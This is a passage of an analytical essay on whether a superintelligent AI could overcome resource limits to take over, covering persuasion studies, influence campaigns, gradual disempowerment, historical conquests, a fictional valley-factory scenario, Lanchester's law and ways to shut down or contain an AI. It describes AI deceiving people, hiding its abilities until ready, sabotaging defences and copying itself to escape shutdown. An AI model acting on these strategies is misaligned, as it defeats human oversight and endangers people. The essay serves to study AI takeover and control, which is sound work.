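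His argument applies well to a project that looks like an army, but less well to one that looks like an ordinary business. A factory that made delivery drones for real customers would get its permits in the usual way, and its workers would have nothing to report until somebody used the drones for something else.

### Paying and persuading people

One of Lee's readers replied that he could earn money from remote jobs and use it to hire people in cities he would never visit. An AI could do the same. It could buy labour and materials from anyone who asks few questions, but it could not legally buy a permit, and large payments would leave records that banks examine.

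Persuasion could help a superintelligence gain human cooperation where money does not. In a large study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had British adults discuss political issues with 19 AI models for an average of nine minutes. The models were most persuasive when told to offer facts and evidence, though the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving them personal information about the listener increased persuasion by less than half a percentage point.

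They also found that a model trained with ten times as much compute was about 1.6 points more persuasive. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take about two million times as much compute. But differences in later training made one version of GPT-4o 3.5 points more persuasive than another, so a developer would not have to rely on more compute alone.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and were paid to prepare. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it. Its advantage seems to come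 mostly from how many claims it can fit into a conversation. Listeners were poor at telling which claims were false.

Changing an opinion is different from getting somebody to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked people to sign real petitions. The approaches that changed opinions the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

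| What the AI tried to change | People | Effect soon afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political opinions, 19 models | 76,977 | 8.3 points with a basic instruction, 10.6 when told to give facts | 36% to 42% left after a month, for one model |
| Signing a petition | 14,779 | 12.8 points in one experiment, 19.7 in another | – |
| Political opinions, compared with experts | 6,923, including the donors below | 12.9 points, against 7.3 for human persuaders | 1.9 points after a median of ten months, against 0.4 |
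| Share of a £1 bonus given to charity | 2,888 | 21.3 points, against 6.6 for canvassers | None detectable after about 4.5 months |

A 20-point increase is very useful to someone who needs a few hundred workers and can approach thousands. It is much less useful with the one official handling the permit, who has rules to follow and also hears from the neighbours. If the application took a year, most of the effect of a single conversation would have worn off by the time of the decision. The AI could keep talking to the official, but researchers have not yet tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or add to it.

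The experiments may also overstate what AI can do outside them. Researchers paid the participants to take part, whereas most people can close a chat window. Someone deciding whether to break the law for an AI also has much more to lose than someone signing a petition or giving away part of a £1 bonus. On the other hand, these models out-argued experts in writing without being superintelligent, though that does not mean a superintelligence could talk anybody into anything.

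### Deceiving people

An AI that cannot persuade people to help with its real project might get their help by lying about what the project is. Influence campaigns offer some evidence about whether this would work, because they also depend on people who do not know whom they are helping.

OpenAI rates the influence campaigns it finds from 1 to 6 by how far they spread. The Record reported that no campaign in OpenAI's first report, in 2024, scored above 2. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably came from China. OpenAI rated one such campaign a 1 because most of its posts got little or no response.

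In October 2026 the company reported a Russian campaign, the first it had rated 5. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that the operators ran a research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. According to Lautman's *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, the centre paid them salaries and published more than 60 articles, many of them original research. The operators also tricked schools in Peru into holding events about Ukraine by posing as education officials, faking the kind of authorisation that Luuk's simulated agents had to wait for.

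An Iranian campaign in the same report placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen real news outlets, under the names of seven invented journalists. OpenAI gave that part of the campaign a rating of 4. The Iranians also used ChatGPT to write social media comments, which typically drew fewer than 100 likes, views or replies, many of them from the campaign's own accounts.

The same operators therefore had very different results depending on whether they used somebody else's reputation. Readers trusted the news outlets and ignored the unknown accounts, even though AI could produce as many comments as the operators wanted.

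AI also played a smaller part in the Russian success than the headlines suggest. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the Russians used AI to make fake material, but this was a minority of the workload. They used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and in some of these they took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI could not confirm all of their claims.

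The researchers are probably the most relevant people in this story for somebody who wants a chemical plant. They did honest work for a hidden employer because the work seemed legitimate and they were paid. Many of the plant's builders and suppliers might do the same. But a chemical plant, unlike a research centre, needs a safety inspection, and an owner hiding its purpose would have to fool engineers who know what its equipment is for.

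OpenAI could investigate the operators because their use of its service left records. A rogue AI running on unmonitored computers would leave no such records with a supplier. The public record also omits undetected campaigns, so it is a poor guide to how often deception succeeds.

### Authority that people hand over

If people gave an AI authority because it did its job well, it might not have to pay, persuade or deceive anyone. Suppose a plant manager lets an AI choose suppliers, then approve payments, and eventually run the reactors. The AI would control a plant with genuine permits and a well-known owner.

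Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen to whole societies without any AI planning it. People influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need them. Workers receive about 60% of US national output. States need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. If AI did most of this work, governments and companies would have less reason to care what people wanted. States that live on oil revenue tend to depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of states that live on taxes from AI companies.

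Competition makes people go along with leaving decisions to AI, because a company that checks every decision will be slower than one that does not. Suppose companies that leave most decisions to AI grow by 10% a year, more cautious companies grow by 5%, and each group starts with half the market. After 15 years the first group has about two-thirds of the market, and after 50 years about 91%. These growth rates are invented, but they show how human control could become rare even if half of all managers never gave it up.

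Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments, markets and culture would correct one another. A government could tax AI companies and give the money to people who had lost their wages, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes. The companies could spend some of their profits on lobbying. People might even become richer while having less and less say. They add that making each AI obey its owner would not be enough to prevent this, because the owners would be under the same pressure.

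People already delegate some tasks to AI for convenience. Companies sell personal agents that can send email and spend money through accounts that users connect, and Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. So far, users can still disconnect their accounts, and Anthropic's engineers can reject the code.

The usual reply to the argument, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI, relies on that ability. Owners can switch a system off, courts can order them to, and regulators can withdraw a licence. In one precedent, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 after its flight-control software had contributed to two crashes. They had not grounded it after the first crash. The decision was easier because everyone could see the failure and airlines had other planes.

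Taking authority back is harder when an organisation depends on whoever holds it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. More than 90% of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. A company whose AI ran its accounts, supply chain and factories could have the same trouble removing it, especially if the people who once did those jobs had retired and nobody had trained replacements.

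The reply also fails if nobody can tell that something is wrong, or if the regulators need the same AI to understand the evidence. It may also fail between countries, because a government that switched off its AI could fall behind one that did not. In all these cases the legal right to take control remains, but people would lose too much by using it or would use it too late.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is a weakness, since people might stop the process after an early failure, as regulators did when they grounded the 737 MAX. Kulveit and colleagues explain well why each person would hand over a little more control, but they make a weaker case that nobody would react before it was too late.

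### Small groups that took over large societies

Small groups have sometimes gained control of millions of people. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo describes three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec empire in just over two years. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean.

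Kokotajlo thinks better technology only partly explains the conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training could have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the invaders were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had more experience of conquest. He concludes that an AI with a modest advantage and very few resources might take over the world, perhaps without inventing any new physical technology. He says that he is not a historian and that three cases prove nothing about AI.

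The Norman conquest of England in 1066 is another common example. It differs from the others because William of Normandy brought several thousand men and probably was not badly outnumbered at Hastings. The conquest is remarkable because a small foreign elite then ruled perhaps two million people. The Normans took over the land and the church, built castles, and kept much of the English system of counties, courts and taxes.

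| Conquest | Technology | Disease | Local allies | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–1521 | Steel, horses and cannon, all new to Mexico | Smallpox, from 1520 | 80,000 to 200,000 warriors at the end | He defeated the Spanish force sent to arrest him, and its survivors joined him |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | Guns, steel and horses | An epidemic before he arrived | Some Inca generals and other local groups | He arrived as a civil war was ending |
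| Afonso, by 1513 | Better ships and armour, though some enemies had more cannon | None | Crucial in several places | Hard to judge |
| Normans, 1066 | Heavy cavalry, then castles | None | Few at first | A Norwegian army had invaded the north a few weeks earlier |

Historians disagree most about how much disease mattered. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a history textbook, credits smallpox as much as military resources and strategy for the fall of the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped cause the civil war. Kokotajlo points out that smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and that Afonso succeeded without it. He later replied to a critic that the defenders would still have far outnumbered the Spanish after a 90% loss.

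The critic answered that a society which loses most of its people also becomes disorganized, because its commanders are dead, its fields are empty, and nobody knows whose orders to follow. This seems right about Peru, where the Spanish met an empire that had just fought a civil war. It does not explain how Afonso captured ports, but he did not try to govern the empires behind them.

Luck is hard to measure because people remember the winners. Kokotajlo thinks the conquistadors had few failures. But Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that tried to arrest Cortés, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Even Afonso failed to take Aden in 1513.

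The comparison with AI is also weak because an AI in a data centre has no ships or cannon. As one commenter at Understanding AI notes, the Europeans brought their weapons with them and would otherwise have needed decades to make guns. An AI would have to start by getting help from other people, which the conquest also relied on.

In the final attack on Tenochtitlán, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish soldiers, and at least 98% of his army was local. Many of his allies already hated Aztec rule. Kokotajlo therefore suggests imagining a war between people who take advice from AI and people who do not, after which the AI advisers turn out to be in charge. The Spanish similarly broke their treaties and took power over their allies.

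Pizarro exploited a different weakness, the Inca empire's obedience to one man. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* describes the emperor Atahualpa as feeling safe because he had about 40,000 men nearby. Once Pizarro took Atahualpa hostage, he could give orders through him, and much of the empire obeyed. Social constraints protect a society best when many people can refuse, because if everyone follows one person, an outsider needs to control only that person.

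Cortés also ruled Tenochtitlán through its captive emperor, but only until the city rebelled in 1520. His men still had their steel, horses and cannon, but they had far fewer allies than they would a year later, and they suffered heavy losses fighting their way out at night.

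## The "James Bond villain" scenario

Cortés nearly lost everything that night because he had better weapons than his enemies but too few people. An AI could end up in the same position. Suppose the AI weapon designer in the data centre earns money and sets up a company with a human director. The company buys a disused factory in a remote valley and hires 50 people, who believe they are making parts for survey drones. After 18 months the factory has produced 30 copies of a weapon that no army can match.

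Then an accountant at one of the suppliers notices that the company's orders make no sense for its stated business, and calls the police. When officers arrive, the AI uses the weapon on them. The government evacuates the valley, cuts off the electricity and sends in the air force. The AI shoots down several aircraft, but the air force has hundreds more, and the AI can't replace the weapons it loses. Within a week the factory is in ruins and the owner of the data centre has switched off the AI's computers.

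The AI loses in this story even though its weapon works perfectly. It would also lose if it attacked before anyone noticed it but 30 weapons were too few to win.

### Five conditions for a human victory

To win in this way, people have to detect that the AI is doing something dangerous, locate it, agree to act against it, be able to reach it, and do all of this before it has grown too strong. If each of these five conditions had an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, people would win only about a third of the time. At 95% each, they would win about 77% of the time. Nobody knows the real odds, and the conditions affect one another. An open attack, for example, makes it much easier to detect the AI and to agree to fight it.

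Software is easier to hide than a factory, which has workers, suppliers and a large electricity bill. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company's servers kept going for days, and they were not even trying to build anything.

Large data centres are easy to locate, since Epoch AI can study them from satellite images, but smaller groups of chips are harder to find. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that two countries that agreed to control AI chips could trace 98.5% of existing ones. If the world had 20 million such chips, the untraced 1.5% would be 300,000, nearly 19 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3. The estimate also assumes that both governments are already looking for the chips.

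Agreement may be the hardest condition to meet, because the evidence will probably be unclear until the AI attacks. The factory in the valley might have genuine permits, a respectable owner, and support from a government that values the jobs. If the factory is in another country, bombing it on suspicion could start a war.

People might also know exactly where the AI is and still be unable to reach it safely. RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, has described a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. Destroying those systems would harm the people the attack was meant to protect.

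The time a government has to respond depends on how fast the AI's industry doubles. In the year a government might need to act, the industry would grow to twice its original size if it doubled every year, and to about 4,000 times if it doubled every month.

People can stop the AI only if all five conditions hold, so it needs to prevent only one to survive. But people get many chances to notice something. If the accountant misses the strange orders, a bank clerk or a safety inspector might spot them a month later.

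### Chess without pieces

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, an essay in The Intrinsic Perspective, that a lone superintelligence would lose to humanity however cleverly it acted. The essay had appeared by 23 May 2021, the date of its earliest reader comment.

Hoel imagines an AI that is 100 times smarter than people at every kind of problem people solve. In an ordinary game of chess, even a top human player could at best draw against it. But if the AI started with only its king and pawns, Hoel thinks he could easily win, even though he doesn't play much.

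His next example is StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. He grants that the AI would win from an equal start. But he thinks great human players would probably beat it consistently if it had to start 30 seconds late. Thinking 100 times as fast as they do would not make the AI's game run 100 times as fast. Hoel adds that intelligence often matters less as games become more complex, because small random events have larger effects and each player knows less about the other. The size and position of an army then matter more.

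Hoel ends with an imaginary game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent must take over every nation on Earth without dying. It resembles a game of StarCraft in which the AI has a single worker and human bases cover the rest of the map. He concludes that no strategy could win it consistently, and that an intelligent AI would know that.

He is right that people usually judge intelligence by contests in which everything else is equal. A chess rating compares players who start with the same pieces, so it does not measure how many pieces the better player could do without. Computer chess offers some evidence on that. In 2007 the program Rybka played eight games against the Estonian grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest, starting each a pawn down, and won 5½–2½. More recently, a version of Leela Chess Zero trained to play without a queen has beaten many strong players in fast games. But no program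 with only a king and pawns could beat a competent player who had all the usual pieces. Skill can make up for a surprisingly large handicap, especially against an opponent with little time to think, but not for an extreme one.

An AI in a data centre begins with almost nothing, so its handicap looks extreme. But Hoel's games differ from the world in ways that could reduce it:

- Chess pieces never change sides, whereas most of the army that took Tenochtitlán for Cortés was local.
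- A chess player knows that the game has begun. An AI would probably begin as a product that people pay for, supply with electricity and connect to their accounts.
- One player controls all the human bases on Hoel's map, but the real world has nearly 200 governments, and some of them are enemies.
- The number of pieces in chess can only fall, whereas an AI can copy itself onto any suitable computer it gets access to.

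Other differences between chess and taking over the world favour people. People could try to unplug an AI, which the rules of chess don't allow. Chess programs became strong by playing millions of practice games, but an AI can't practise taking over the world. It might run simulations, but they would be only as good as its knowledge of how governments and armies behave in a situation that has never happened.

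Some of Hoel's readers accepted his reasoning but doubted how much it proved. One pointed out that the argument depends heavily on the word "consistently". An AI with only a 1% chance of winning would almost always lose, yet if 100 such AIs each tried independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63%. The attempts would not be independent, though, since people would be on guard after the first. The same reader thought that an AI would have little reason to try, because finding a safe niche is much easier than conquering the world, brings more benefits and carries fewer risks.

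Another reader at The Intrinsic Perspective expected people to hand over control voluntarily, much as Kulveit and colleagues later argued. By the time anyone objected, the AI would hold most of the pieces and people would be in the unwinnable position. This seems the more serious objection, because it applies even if everything Hoel says about chess is true.

### Lanchester's square law

The British engineer Frederick Lanchester studied how far better weapons can make up for smaller numbers, in his 1916 book *Aircraft in Warfare*. Suppose one side has A fighters, who each destroy α enemies an hour, and the other has B fighters, who each destroy β. Their losses are then:

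dA/dt = −βB

dB/dt = −αA

These equations imply that αA² − βB² stays the same throughout the battle, so side A wins if αA² is larger than βB² at the start. A side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its size. Size is squared because a larger force has more guns and also more targets that the enemy must destroy.

A force one tenth the size of its opponent therefore needs units that are each 100 times as effective to match it. If the AI in the valley faced 3,000 aircraft with its 30 weapons, each weapon would have to be 10,000 times as effective as an aircraft.

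That result assumes that all the aircraft fight at once. Humanity would lose much of the advantage of its numbers if it were disunited. If ten countries each sent 300 aircraft, one country after another, each battle would use up only a hundredth as much of the AI's strength as a battle against all 3,000, and the ten battles together would use up a tenth as much. Each of the AI's weapons would then have to be only 1,000 times as effective as an aircraft.

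Germany's Messerschmitt Me 262, the first jet fighter to see regular combat, is an example of an advanced weapon that lost to greater production. It flew about 160 kilometres an hour faster than the best Allied fighters, but Germany built only about 1,400 of them. Germany was also short of fuel, trained pilots and the metals that jet engines need, and because of the metal shortage the engines often wore out within 25 hours. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union built more than 150,000 aircraft in 1944 alone.

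On 18 March 1945, 37 of these jets attacked a force of 1,221 American bombers and 632 escorting fighters. They shot down 13 planes and lost three. Per plane, the jets destroyed about 217 times as many enemy planes as the Americans did. But the Americans had 50 times as many planes, so by the square law the jets would have had to be about 2,500 times as effective to match them. The comparison is crude, because most of the American planes never came near a jet. Still, the jets destroyed less than 1% of the attacking force, and Germany surrendered seven weeks later.

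Real battles follow Lanchester's law only loosely. The mathematician J. H. Engel found in 1954 that similar equations closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but later researchers found a poor fit for larger battles such as Kursk.

The law also assumes that each side can find and shoot at the other, so it doesn't apply to an AI in hiding. A thousand aircraft are no more useful than one against an enemy nobody can find. If both sides fire blindly into an area, strength is proportional to numbers, and a force one tenth the size needs ten times the effectiveness to match its opponent, rather than a hundred.

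Cyberattacks and diseases fit the law even less well, because the attacker needs no factory to replace its losses and the defenders' numbers can be a weakness. A program that exploits a flaw in one computer can be copied for almost nothing and used on every computer with the same flaw, so owning a million of those computers doesn't make the defenders any stronger. A disease multiplies inside the people it infects and spreads more easily in a large, crowded population.

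### Waiting until it is ready

The AI in the valley makes an obvious mistake by fighting with only 30 weapons. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a takeover in which the AI avoids that mistake. After improving itself, it enters a covert preparation phase, hiding its abilities and intentions while it gathers resources. It acts openly only when it is strong enough not to need secrecy. Bostrom adds that a superintelligence would not choose a plan if people today can already see how it would fail, which would rule out most film plots in which the humans win.

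The reply is strong against the story of the valley because it removes the assumption that the AI reveals itself too early. It is weaker if the preparation takes a long time. Suppose a secret project has a 5% chance of discovery each month. Its chance of staying secret is 54% for one year and 29% for two. If the monthly risk is 1%, the two-year chance rises to 79%. An AI that needed only software might be ready within days, but one that needed factories, mines and hundreds of workers would probably take longer and face the higher monthly risk, so resource constraints also make secrecy harder.

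Some AIs would also have good reasons not to wait. Developers often replace their models, and an AI that expected its successor to have different goals might prefer a small chance of winning now to none later. It might also fear that a rival AI would act first, or it might overestimate its own strength. The "James Bond villain" ending is therefore most likely with an AI that is hurried, mistaken or only slightly more capable than people. Defeating such an AI early would be weak evidence that people could defeat a patient superintelligence.

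### Very many AIs of human ability

Hoel's argument depends on the AI being alone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drops that assumption in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argues that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Like Hoel, he treats numbers and resources as more important than intelligence, but in his scenario the AIs have the numbers.

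His estimate of the numbers uses a fact about how AI is made: training a model takes far more computation than running it. Karnofsky assumed that someone would train a human-level AI in about 2036, using 10³⁰ calculations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computation for the training would then be enough to run copies for a total of:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

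The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times as many workers as Google or Intel employed, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, or find ways to run more copies on the same chips.

Karnofsky's estimate dates from 2022, and both of its inputs were guesses. With the roughly 10²⁶ calculations used in recent training runs, the same method gives about 32,000 copies. That is enough for a very large research department but far too few to rival humanity. If the computation available to one project grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of AI chips do now, it would take about ten years to grow 10,000-fold and reach his figure. More efficient software could shorten that time, as could using all of a developer's chips, since a developer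 owns many more than one training run needs.

Three hundred million AI copies would still have no bodies, and Karnofsky admits that people could attack or switch off the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and build equipment without being shut down. It could officially belong to human allies whom the AIs had paid, deceived or threatened. AIs inside a company might also pretend to be doing their normal work. Once a headquarters had enough allies and weapons, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. They might know that it was breaking laws but not how dangerous it was.

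Like the factory in the valley, the headquarters can't defend itself while it is small. Karnofsky expects people to solve much of this problem for the AIs. Companies would run huge numbers of them because they were profitable, and might let them operate robots, vehicles and military drones. The AIs could behave well for years and then turn on people all at once. He compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless, isolated revolts and wait until they see a chance to win together.

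Keeping the number of AIs small might not be safer. Karnofsky thinks that if there were few AIs, one that escaped could make many copies of itself and would have little competition for server space.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the AIs would cooperate. Copies of one model may share its goals, but models from rival companies might not. A single AI could ruin the conspiracy for all the others by reporting it to its owners. As with the factory workers, if each of 1,000 groups of AIs independently had a 1% chance of reporting the plan, it would almost certainly come out. But AIs trained by similar methods on similar data may not act independently, so if one group keeps quiet, the others may be likely to as well.

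### Defences that also advance

In *My response to AI 2027*, a July post on his website, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that stories of AI takeover often leave out the fact that an AI that prepares for years also gives people years to prepare. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, a superintelligence called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons.

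Buterin objects that the leading AI in this scenario gains almost godlike powers while everybody else's defences stay much as they are now. In the same scenario, people cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He writes that if the strongest AI could cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could at least install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

Buterin estimates how much such measures would slow an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission to a quarter, rapid testing to a third of what remained, and a stronger immune response by another factor of 1.5, for an 18-fold reduction in total. He gives a range of 10 to 20 and thinks this would be enough to stop even measles, but that holds only near the top of the range. A person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one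 or fewer, so outbreaks would die out. With a tenfold cut, each person would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, and the disease would keep spreading. Buterin does expect better technology to achieve reductions well beyond this range.

Buterin says such defences can work only if three conditions hold. Local authorities that Consensus-1 does not control must run physical security. Consensus-1 must not be able to hack their defences and disable them immediately, and it must not control information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

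He thinks people could meet all three. An attacker with a better bug-finder would have the advantage at first, but once software developers had similar tools, they could find the flaws before releasing their programs. To protect people against persuasion, he wants them to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Politicians, officials and key company staff would need these first, since their decisions would matter most.

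The defences would not have to be perfect. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose, so a high chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it. Buterin calls his arguments speculative and says they become stronger the later superintelligence arrives.

### Who would build the defences

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, answers that nobody in the *AI 2027* scenario could build defences against the hostile AIs. In the scenario's worse ending, people never learn how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The only superintelligences are hostile ones that people trust, and they would quietly sabotage any defence that could stop them. Kokotajlo also thinks a six-month lead would probably be enough for the hostile AIs to win, though he agrees that a real conflict would be messier than the one in the scenario.

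Others in the discussion disagreed about how much such a lead would matter. Davidson thought a six-month delay would be fine, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. But installing millions of air filters would also take years, so slow construction hinders the defenders too, and helps them most if they start early.

Davidson also suggested a way to catch sabotage. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defences and ask human experts for a separate list. If the experts had a good idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to suspect the AI. Kokotajlo replied that the AI could run many impressive defence projects while leaving out the ones that worked, and that its critics would never persuade enough people that it was hostile. He compared this to how the public fails to force large companies to reform.

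Yudkowsky doubted that people would build defences in time even without sabotage. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asked why nobody had built an AI to talk them out of these delusions. The example supports his point that defences often arrive late, but it is weak evidence of what people would do if they believed their lives were at stake.

Several participants thought the outcome would depend on how many independent AIs there were. The researcher Abram Demski argued that Buterin's defences require a world with many more competing powers than *AI 2027* describes. Even hundreds of companies might not be enough, because they would all train their AIs in similar ways. Lukas Finnveden expected several hostile superintelligences to cooperate against people and divide the gains. Another participant suggested that one of them might prefer to make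 a deal with humanity and help defeat the others in return for a larger share. Thane Ruthenis replied that people would have no way to make it keep its promise.

Buterin's argument seems right for a world where several AIs of similar strength have different goals and at least one is trustworthy. But defences would protect people much less if the AI running them were the attacker or its ally. In terms of the five conditions, people who depended on such an AI might not detect the threat, and would have trouble reaching the AI if they did.

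### RAND's study of extinction

In a 2025 study, a RAND team examined whether an AI could cause the most extreme outcome, human extinction, leaving aside whether it would want to. The physical scientist Michael Vermeer, who led the study and worked with an engineer and a mathematician, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

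The team looked at three possible causes of extinction: nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. Even a disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. The team concluded that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, because there are so many people living in so many places. They could not rule out extinction from disease or climate change.

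Vermeer lists four capabilities that an AI would need:

1. It has to adopt human extinction as a goal.
2. It has to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It has to persuade people to help it and hide what it is doing for long enough.
4. It has to be able to keep going without people, since it would need to continue the attack after society began to collapse.

The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these four would fail, and that the task would be immensely difficult even with all of them. But they thought somebody could plausibly create such an AI, perhaps by accident. Vermeer recommends more research on AI safety, fewer nuclear weapons and better monitoring for pandemics. He opposes stopping AI development altogether, because people value its benefits and the danger is very uncertain.

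The fourth capability is the most closely connected to resource constraints. An AI that killed the people who run power stations and chip factories would soon stop working unless robots could do their jobs. It would therefore need something close to Binder's fully automated economy before it could attack safely.

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, argues that RAND had no reason to assume a superintelligence would use only the three methods in its study. One reader replied that any AI would have a limited set of tools, and that critics should name a method RAND had missed. The reader has a point, but RAND's hypothesis was about what people can describe, so even a careful test can't cover a method nobody has thought of.

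The group's better objection is that an AI could take control without killing nearly everyone. Conquerors usually kill enough people to convince the rest that resistance is hopeless. In May 1940 German bombs killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's nine million inhabitants, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction later, and people would keep the power stations running in the meantime.

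Control is therefore a much easier goal than extinction, and RAND's finding is only weak evidence that people would defeat a superintelligence. But the figure of 0.01% makes conquest look easier than it is. The Dutch gave up because a German army had already overrun much of the country and was threatening to bomb another city. If everyone knew that the AI in the valley had only 30 weapons and could not make more, it could have killed more people than died in Rotterdam without making anyone surrender.

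## What existing weapons could do

The government in the story of the valley wins with ordinary aircraft and control of the electricity supply, which it can use because it knows where the factory and the data centre are. An AI with copies on computers all over the world would have no single location to attack. Others might not dare to attack an AI that worked for a nuclear-armed government, even if its location were well known.

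### An AI in a few known data centres

The simplest response is to cut the power, since chips stop working without electricity, however intelligent the AI is. But data centres usually have batteries and diesel generators, often with a day or more of fuel, and some have their own gas turbines. People would therefore have to cut off the fuel as well as the grid. They would also have to keep the power off, because the AI's files would still be on the drives and the AI could run again once power returned.

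Disconnecting the AI from the network would leave it running but unable to send orders, move money or copy itself elsewhere, and investigators could study it. Pulling out the fibre-optic cables would be more reliable than changing settings in software that the AI might control. Neither method would undo what the AI had already done, such as placing an order with a factory or storing a copy of itself on somebody else's computers.

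Bombing the building would work even if an uncooperative owner or armed guards kept people out. Its main advantage over a power cut is that the damage lasts, because so few factories can make advanced AI chips that nobody could quickly replace several hundred thousand of them. But it might kill the staff and destroy the evidence of what the AI had been doing.

Five American companies own so much of this hardware that a government with their cooperation could switch off most of the world's AI compute without using force. The buildings that house it are more scattered. If the world's AI used 30 gigawatts, for example, even a site as large as New Carlisle would account for only a few per cent of that power.

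Backups probably matter more than the choice of weapon. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about a terabyte if each parameter needs one byte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits a second could send it abroad in about 13 minutes. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so destroying one building would not destroy the model. However, a backup cannot run until somebody loads it onto suitable chips. Shutting down a few data centres would therefore work well if people also controlled the other places that could run the AI, and if they acted before it copied itself beyond their control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) advises developers to prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI, and governments to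 protect model files better.

### How far an AI could spread

An AI that wanted to copy itself widely would have to rent computers or break into them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models with their safeguards disabled can break into a well-defended imitation of a company network. The testers planted no weaknesses for the models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models succeeded without human help in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

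GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, a million dollars would pay for about 6,000 such attacks. But nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The test implies that an AI this strong could probably spread through some real company networks, but not that it could get past a capable security team.

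An AI that broke into a computer might not be able to run on it. An office laptop might have 16 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of a terabyte-sized model would need more than 60 laptops, and it would run very slowly because they would have to keep exchanging data. Such an AI could hide stored copies almost anywhere, but to run at a useful speed it would need AI chips or a much smaller version of itself. People looking for a running copy would therefore not have to search every computer in the world, but the places worth searching could still include hundreds of thousands of chips that no government had traced.

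### Electromagnetic pulse

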